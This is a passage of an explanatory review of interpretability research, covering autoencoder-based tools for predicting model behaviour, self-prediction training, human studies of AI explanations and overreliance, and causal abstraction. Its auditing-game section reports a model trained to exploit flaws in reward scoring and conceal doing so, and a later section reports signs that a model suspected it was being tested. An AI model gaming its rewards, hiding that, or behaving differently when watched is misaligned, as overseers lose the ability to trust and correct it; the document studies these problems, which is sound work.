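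| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B, with a version of that model that reasons before answering, or with the full set of claims before the team removed any. The team also tried allowing more uses of each tool and having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the instructions and settings overnight, but neither change made a difference.

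The predictors did sometimes use the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The team tested whether adding that the chatbot must reply in natural language would help. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma's activations represented MiniLM's limitation, so Opus correctly lowered its estimated probability that this addition would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

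In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc" without being told to. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned lists of famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen "xqc" because the streamer was famous, and wrongly lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

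Such mistakes were common because the descriptions usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Of the 479 true claims the team examined, only three (0.6%) came with a description that explicitly said the feature caused the behaviour. Such descriptions made up 0.02% of all those the predictor had read. Reading the descriptions for every position in the conversation would have raised the share of claims with such a description to only 1.2%.

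When the descriptions mentioned no cause, Opus tended to conclude that there wasn't one. The natural-language autoencoder lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Vaguer hints of a connection were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation.

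### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

The same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games, where researchers plant a behaviour in a model and an auditor has to discover it. The researchers plant the behaviour by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a narrow set of examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed supposed flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit these flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

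The auditor, another language model, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not to the shared motive behind them.

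A planted motive is easy to notice because it is unrelated to the conversation. If a user asks for an omelette recipe and the description of the activations mentions flaws in scoring programs, an auditor has an obvious clue. For models trained to conceal a secret word, Karvonen and colleagues similarly describe looking for concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the conversation. With randomNum, however, everything relevant was already in the prompt. Even if a description had mentioned the parameter names, the predictor could not have learned from it whether those names mattered more than the rest of the script.

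The auditing result may also depend on information stored in the autoencoder's own weights. The autoencoder began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the invented study. Some of its descriptions could have come from those weights rather than from the activations it was given. That would be a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model was using in a particular answer, though not for an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

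Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the tool mainly for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, a fault that nobody had planted. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They confirmed this hypothesis, which the descriptions alone could not have established, when they found prompts translated into English next to answers still in the original language.

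Karvonen and colleagues doubt that people need the tool even for this. They described the Russian answers and three other cases from the autoencoder paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes or any activations. For every case, each model included the reported cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, the result suggests that for many behaviours it is harder to choose between explanations than to think of them.

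### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested tools, but they also gave predictors the self-explanations of two Qwen models, and these did not help either. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations and got different results, so the difference between tools and self-explanations can't be the whole reason the results differ.

The prompts probably account for much of the difference. In the tables, each person has about ten labelled features, and the changed question alters one or two of them. An explanation that ranks the features is likely to include the ones that matter. A real conversation can contain more than a thousand words and symbols, and the cause of the model's behaviour may be something nobody would think to list, such as the name of a parameter. CHIVE also selects for unexpected behaviours, so the ordinary reasons a model tends to give are more likely to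 be wrong.

Additional tests by Mayne and colleagues also suggest that the tables were an easy case. On written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the main tasks. But those questions differ from the tables in subject as well as format, and gains were also low for the self-driving car. Testing both sets of prompts with the same predictors and both kinds of explanation would help separate these causes.

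Predictors could read activations but were not allowed to change them, because changing the model or the prompt would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This ruled out the kind of intervention that researchers used to study Claude's addition. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that some effects may be impossible to predict without an intervention, so the best possible score is unknown.

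*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what researchers can learn when they can intervene. The researchers asked two models, DeepSeek and Gemma, to judge who was at fault in a personal conflict, with or without a suggestion that the author of the account was at fault. The suggestion reduced DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and Gemma's from 76.2% to 72.6%. Yet DeepSeek explicitly mentioned the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses, and Gemma in only 4.

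To find where the suggestion acted, they kept each response fixed and compared its next-word probabilities with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to edit the activations so that one set of probabilities turned into the other. The most important edits were often at the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. When they copied activations at those positions between runs of the original models, they found that the positions carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. The researchers already knew the cause and wanted to find its path through the model, whereas a predictor with read-only tools has to work out whether there is a cause at all.

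### When nobody can run the experiment

Anyone who can query Gemma can rename the parameters and see the result, so they don't need a tool to predict it. The tools would be more valuable for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic reports that natural-language autoencoders found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

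Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the signs indirectly, by seeing whether they varied as they should. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the signs became less frequent or stayed level in every test. The signs became more frequent when the researchers added to Claude's activations a pattern associated with being tested. Both results support the view that the tool detects something related to suspicion.

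Neither result shows that the suspicion changed what Claude did. That is a causal claim, and the tools did not help predictors judge causal claims in cases researchers could check. Karvonen and colleagues therefore consider their result most important as a warning about cases that nobody can check.

### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to train models. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions with known answers. Each question showed the model one of its own conversations, described an edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. They trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on experiments that it had designed and run on itself.

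Both models became much better at predicting the results of new experiments, and they matched roughly what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved from reading the conversations. They also improved on a kind of question they had not been trained on. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a story, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of the cases where it would not, which raised its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. The larger model always said no before training and rarely said yes afterwards, so its accuracy rose only to about 56%.

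Learning to explain a behaviour was harder than learning to predict it. Models trained to write out the causes produced explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations described specific effects confidently and were often wrong.

A model may get better at predicting itself by learning from training examples how it usually behaves, as an outsider could, without any access to its own workings. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, then trained both on examples about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. This comparison is fairer than swapping explanations between models because the outsider had plenty of evidence about the model it was predicting. An earlier study of the same two models had found an advantage for self-prediction when the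 only possible cause was a hint in the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence of a closer connection by studying what happens when a model's behaviour changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. They based the correct explanations on the model's behaviour before training. A second part of the training kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original, but that behaviour still shifted a little, so some explanations that were right for the original model were wrong for the trained one.

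In those cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for judgements of personal conflicts, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The model had never received an example based on the new behaviour. When the researchers left out the part of the training that limited the shift, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

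They also copied activations from one multiple-choice prompt to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Copying that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose behaviour they had allowed to shift freely. This suggests that the model used some of the same activations to answer and to explain.

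Karvonen and colleagues' comparison could have missed such a connection because it scored each model's predictions against the original model's behaviour, so a model that correctly described a change in itself would have scored lower. However, Guo and colleagues asked about one part of the prompt that they had chosen in advance, and the model had only a few possible answers. Their experiments don't show whether a model could find an unexpected cause by itself, as Gemma would have to do to explain its mistake about randomNum.

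## What happens when people are shown explanations

The predictors in those studies were mostly language models. People may skim an explanation, misread it or find it reassuring, so researchers also have to test explanations on people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Seeing how a simple model worked made people better at predicting its output. It did not make them follow its good predictions more closely, and it made them worse at noticing a large mistake.

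### The apartment-price experiments

The model was a linear regression, with one fixed weight for each feature. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people from an online marketplace for small tasks to five groups. One group of 252 had no model. The others differed in how many features the model used and whether they could see its formula:

| | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
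|---|---|---|
| Two features | 248 people | 247 people |
| Eight features | 247 people | 256 people |

The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The eight-feature model also used facts such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, and every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment. Almost the only difference between the groups was therefore how the researchers presented the model.

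Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each estimate, and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than even those who saw no formula.

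Being able to simulate the model didn't help people use it. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions. But those who saw the two-feature formula gave estimates no closer to those predictions than those who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden.

The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The first was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The second apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. There, people who saw the formula made larger errors than those who didn't, and people with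 no model made smaller errors than either group.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the prediction:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ is the revised one and *m* is the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of 0.5. The simple visible model again had no more influence than the complex hidden one. This time, however, seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting the mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

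The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people, half of whom saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before, but the formula made no significant difference among people who saw the message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. The result would also fit if the formula had made people too trusting, since a warning could correct either problem.

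### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

The participants in these experiments were not experts, and a formula gave them little they could check. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested people on their own jobs. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All of them saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the system located the defect. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defective and on faultless products, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. The system alone reached 95.6%. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per image.

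The team repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. But the radiologists with heatmaps rejected slightly fewer of the system's wrong predictions, so their improvement came from following correct predictions more often. A likely reason for the difference between the two experiments is that a factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product and see at once whether a component is missing, while a radiologist still has to interpret a highlighted shadow on an X-ray.

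Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and these can lead people to rely on wrong answers more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with answers from a fictional model. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources. The explanations gave reasons why the answer was correct but did not describe how a model had reached it. When there were no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

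A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), added explanations in ordinary language to an AI system's advice and found a similar pattern. The table shows how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, first without and then with an explanation:

| Participants | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
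| Radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| People using Theta | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| People in the 2026 experiment | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

Only the Siemens workers improved in both columns. In the 2026 experiment, the fall in the last column was not statistically significant, but the paper warns against taking its results as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

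An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive can still raise average accuracy. If the advice is right with probability *p*, and the explanation adds *a* points of accuracy when it is right and costs *b* points when it is wrong, then

net gain = *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

*AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, measured these quantities with 257 medical students, who diagnosed real cases with advice from GPT-4. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right (*a*) and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong (*b*), for an average gain of about 1.9 points. (The paper gives 3.2, which leaves out the loss when the advice was wrong.) With the same *a* and *b*, explanations would help on average whenever the advice was right more than 52% of the time. A trial that reports only average accuracy can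 therefore show a benefit even when explanations have made people worse at catching the system's errors, and catching those errors is often the reason for keeping a person involved.

Some explanations do make errors easier to catch. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so the questions may also have differed in other ways. The evidence that sources help is stronger, because the researchers varied them at random. When answers had no explanation, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of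 the 308 participants never clicked one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also found, in an exploratory study, that people relied less on wrong predictions when explanations were more salient.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people doing classification tasks. People who received an AI prediction and an explanation did better than people who received no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people who received only the prediction by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person given both would outperform a randomly chosen person given only the prediction about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

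Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, and the latter figure is not statistically different from zero. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

Explanations may work well under some conditions that these averages obscure. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies by whether people received feedback, meaning they were told the right answer after each case. It compared people working with AI against the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations.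 When they received both, it did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

Feedback could help by showing people which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave any, and none varied it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. In the apartment experiments, participants saw the real price of every practice apartment, but those apartments were all ordinary, so they could not learn from the feedback how the model handled extra bathrooms.

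Making explanations more convincing does not appear to help people make better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasively a language model argued for a prediction. When the argument was more persuasive, people relied on the predictions more, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and their average accuracy did not improve.

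### Feeling that one understands

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they know how everyday things such as zippers and bicycles work, but lose confidence when asked to explain the mechanism in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect in people who had seen explanations of an AI model. These people felt they understood the model but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases.

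Heatmaps can also leave people more confident than they are accurate. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, gave 455 people sixteen questions about heatmaps for an image classifier. They answered 51% correctly, about the same as guessing, but their average confidence was 73%.

People may also accept an explanation that has nothing to do with the model. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. People guessing alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and those shown the model's prediction were off by 8.4. The error was 8.0 years with an added heatmap made using integrated gradients, and 8.7 with a random heatmap that highlighted the background, but neither differed significantly from the prediction alone. People rated the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable,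 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the model seemed bad at finding faces, but thought the ages sounded right and "sort of went with it".

This is a particular problem for explanations meant as an interface, because satisfied people have less reason to ask more questions. In the Theta experiment, people who saw a correct answer without an explanation or sources rated their likelihood of asking a follow-up question at 71.4%. With an explanation, this fell to 28.2%. It fell almost as much when the answer was wrong, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

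In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett applied this concern to research, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They warned that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand a subject better than they do, and may overlook hypotheses that the tools are poorly suited to test. Scientists could then produce more while understanding less. Messeri and Crockett based this argument on research into how people think, and did not measure scientists using AI. The argument is also weaker in fields that have other ways to test ideas. The mathematicians who studied knots, for example, could search for counterexamples to their first conjecture.

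### Do people do better when they ask the questions?

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed explanation and little time. Defenders of interpretability can reply that an expert who investigates a model, choosing what to ask and following up on the answers, will learn more than someone who only reads what they are given. In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's formula, saw that it put a very high value on bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments so that the model would overprice them. Seeing the same formula made participants less likely to notice the mistake. The researchers, however, were looking for a weakness, knew how linear models work, and had as long as they wanted.

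Letting ordinary users ask questions has not had the same effect. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some explored its explanations on a dashboard, where they could do things like change an applicant's details and see the new prediction. Others got the same kinds of explanation through a chat interface. The chat users understood the system slightly better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much, and a chat version powered by a language model increased this overreliance. The researchers suspect that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do.

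Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave people a better chance to find faults. They trained an additive model, like the one used for pneumonia, on too little data, so its curves contained implausible patterns such as more bicycle rentals in high winds. They told participants that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves, and let them practise on 16 cases with feedback. On new cases, the participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121. Participants also identified where the model went wrong 33% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

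But the half of the participants who could question a chat assistant did only as well as the half who had just written answers to common questions. With 42 participants, many of whom used the help very little, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also had no group without explanations, so common sense and feedback may account for much of the improvement over the model.

The evidence on expertise is more favourable, though mixed. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that experts usually gain more from explanations, while novices are more likely to feel satisfied without having learned much. In two experiments with domain experts, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explaining an AI system's general logic made people better judges of their own ability. They then handed tasks to the system more often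 and with better results. The explanations helped them decide when to use the model without having to find a fault in any one prediction.

In medicine, however, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and that explanations and expertise had inconsistent effects. The radiologists with heatmaps fit this pattern. Knowing machine learning does not prevent the problem either. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites an earlier study in which data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much.

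So expertise seems to help when it lets someone check the explanation, as the Siemens workers could. The claim that it helps people to ask their own questions rests mainly on successful investigations, such as the Sybil audit, which don't show how often investigators find nothing. Testing this claim would require randomly assigning experts either to question a model or to read a fixed explanation of it, which neither these experiments nor the one with the chess grandmasters did.

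### Explanations between colleagues

In experiments, one person usually reads an explanation and makes a decision, but in companies, explanations often pass between people who know different things. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, whose models did things like assess credit risk and predict deaths in hospital. The interviewees described three roles: builders, who make a model; breakers, who look for its faults; and consumers, who use its output. When one person explained a model, the others could compare the explanation with their own idea of how the model should behave.

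This began before the model existed, when colleagues discussed what it should use, and continued after the company put it into service. The interviewees valued explanations partly for building trust among colleagues, such as between data scientists and the people who had to approve or rely on their work. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't improve anyone's individual decisions. If a doctor sees that a model treats asthma as protective and tells its builders, they can change the model for every patient, so doctors who use it later don't have to notice the fault themselves.

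The interviews show what practitioners want from explanations, but they do not measure whether the models or decisions improved. The researchers found the 22 participants through acquaintances and recommendations, and 17 called themselves data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the interviews describe consumers mostly as builders see them. Trust between colleagues can also be misplaced. A manager may approve a faulty model because its heatmap looks sensible, just as easily as a user may accept a wrong prediction for the same reason. A company could guard against this by asking its breakers to predict the model's output on difficult cases before approving it, since people are poor judges of their own understanding.

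## Which facts about a model count as its reasoning

People who can predict a model's output on difficult cases may still know nothing about how the model arrives at it. Whether they understand its reasoning depends on which facts about the model count as reasoning. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have concentrated on four kinds of fact, and each gives a different account of why Claude answered 95 to 36 + 59:

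| What counts as reasoning | Example for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Dependence: how the output would change if the input changed | If the second number had been 49, Claude would have answered 85 |
| Mechanism: the internal steps that produce the output | One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit |
| Content: what the model believes, wants or considers | Claude represented the sum as ending in 5 |
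| Reasons: what the model treats as supporting its answer | Claude answered 95 because the sum was near 92 and ended in 5 |

### Dependence

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a version of the philosopher James Woodward's influential account of explanation in terms of dependence. On this version, to explain an event is to identify what made a difference to it. A good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, control the outcome.

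People often need to know only how changing a model's input would change its output. The Sybil auditors learned that the predicted risk would fall without the electrodes, and anyone who knows that the parameter names caused Gemma's error can rename the parameters. Simulatability tests also measure this kind of knowledge.

For 36 + 59, however, this standard is too weak. If Claude adds two-digit numbers reliably, the facts about how its answer depends on the two numbers are the addition table. Anyone who can add already knows those facts, so someone who had never heard of Claude would count as understanding its reasoning about sums as well as the researchers who traced it. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would also pass, because carrying gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. Two different procedures can give the same answer for every input, like the two ways of counting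 the logs in Oh and Jin's woodpile.

A defender of Woodward can reply that we can ask what would have happened if a state inside the system had been different, as well as if the inputs had been. A person who carries the 1 would answer 85 if they forgot it, but if Claude combines a size estimate with a last digit, it has no carried 1 to forget. This reply saves Woodward's account of explanation, but only by making the internal steps part of what has to be explained.

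### Mechanism

A network has too many internal states to list, so researchers need a way to test whether it carries out an algorithm with only a few steps. The most developed proposal is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any step of the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network lead to matching results.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose we think the network first computes *s* = *x* + *y*, stores the result at some location *L*, and then adds *z*. Given 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm computes *s* = 3 and outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it computes *s* = 9. If we run it on 1, 2 and 3 but replace *s* with the 9 from the other run, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

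We then do the same to the network. We run it on 4, 5 and 6, record the activations at *L*, and copy them into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If *L* holds *x* + *y* and the network uses it as we think, the output should be 12. This step of the algorithm passes if

*C*(*a*; *s* from *a*′) = *N*(*a*; *L* from *a*′)

for every pair of inputs *a* and *a*′. The left side is the algorithm's output for *a* when *s* has the value it would have for *a*′, and the right side is the network's output for *a* when the activations at *L* come from *a*′. Unlike a probe, the swap tests whether the network uses *x* + *y*.

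One successful swap is weak evidence of what *L* holds. In this example, each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so copying the sum of any two of them raises the output by 6. The network would therefore output 12 whether *L* held *x* + *y*, *y* + *z* or *x* + *z*. Copying from a run on 4, 6 and 9 instead would give 13 if *L* held *x* + *y*, 16 if it held *y* + *z*, and 15 if it held *x* + *z*.

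Trained networks rarely pass for every pair, so researchers usually report the proportion of swaps in which the two outputs match. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They found the three numbers separately in the first four layers and only the total in layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers, *x* + *y*, matched better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model processes text from left to right, but none matched fully. An algorithm that added all three numbers in one step matched perfectly at every layer, but only because it computes no partial sums.

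Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the model use different algorithms for different inputs, and found that explanations that cover more inputs tend to be less accurate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the strict definition is all-or-nothing, which makes it hard to reason about partly correct explanations.

To compare the two accounts of 36 + 59, researchers would write each one as an algorithm. One would have a carry as an intermediate value, and the other would have a size estimate and a last digit. Both give 95 without intervention, so researchers would need to swap internal values in ways that make the two algorithms give different answers, such as replacing the values for 6 + 9 with those for 2 + 3. Anthropic intervened on particular groups of features on particular prompts, which is much narrower than testing either algorithm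 across all pairs of sums.

### When too many mechanisms fit

Even a perfect result might not identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

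The network was small enough for an extensive search. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, with 159 ways in total to match their steps to the neurons. The researchers also started from the network, looking for parts that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and could interpret the neurons of each part as logical steps in 535.8 different ways on average. Most of these explanations conflict, because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different steps or place them in different neurons.

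As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, at least up to four. Language models have to use their neurons for far more tasks than that, so they may allow fewer rival explanations, though Méloux and colleagues point out that this remains to be shown.

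*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem with matching an algorithm's steps to a network's activations. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which treat each step as a set of directions in the activations. The paper proves that if any mapping is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions a network fits every algorithm that produces the same outputs.

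Claude's addition shows roughly why. Suppose Claude never carries. Its activations for 36 + 59, which needs a carry, still differ from its activations for 32 + 53, which doesn't. A complicated enough mapping could therefore list the activations for each problem and label them "carry 1" or "carry 0". It could also convert a changed label back into activations that produce the changed answer. The carrying algorithm would then pass every test, even though the mapping was doing the carrying rather than Claude.

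The researchers confirmed this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models could not do this, yet with flexible mappings, an algorithm for the task matched them in 100% of swaps. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem but may miss steps that a network does carry out, because some networks store information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. They found, however, that simpler mappings were enough later in training, which suggests that complexity is relevant.

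Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof and agree that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since the mappings would in principle let people control it. But they argue that not every such algorithm explains what the network does. People usually want to explain more than the cases they have already seen, so a good explanation should also predict new ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as they can tell up from down. A mapping that lists the activations for shapes and faces can't be used to predict what happens with arrows. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which steps found with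 linear mappings helped predict a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as a question about prices in another currency.

Claude's last-digit path has passed a test like this. The feature for 6 + 9 also helped Claude predict the year of a journal volume, a use nobody would have expected from a list of its activations on plain sums. Nobody has tested a carried 1 in Claude in a similar way.

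Another reply is that people don't need a single correct mechanism. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that several explanations can be equally good if each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Any such explanation would satisfy an engineer who only wants to correct Claude's sums. But someone who wants to know whether Claude told the truth about carrying has to choose between two accounts, which is possible only where they predict different results.

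### Content

Even a correct account of the steps might describe only how features raise and lower each other's activations, and leave out what, if anything, Claude took to be true about the numbers. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks people will need to know this about AI systems, because that is how people understand each other. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes explaining models in terms of propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as believing, wanting or supposing, towards a proposition, such as "it is hot outside".

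To understand a model's reasoning, we need to know which propositions it represents and whether it represents them as, for example, beliefs or goals. A list of active concepts leaves this open. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a model that represents "banks often refuse loans to this group" as a belief is very different from one that represents it as a goal.

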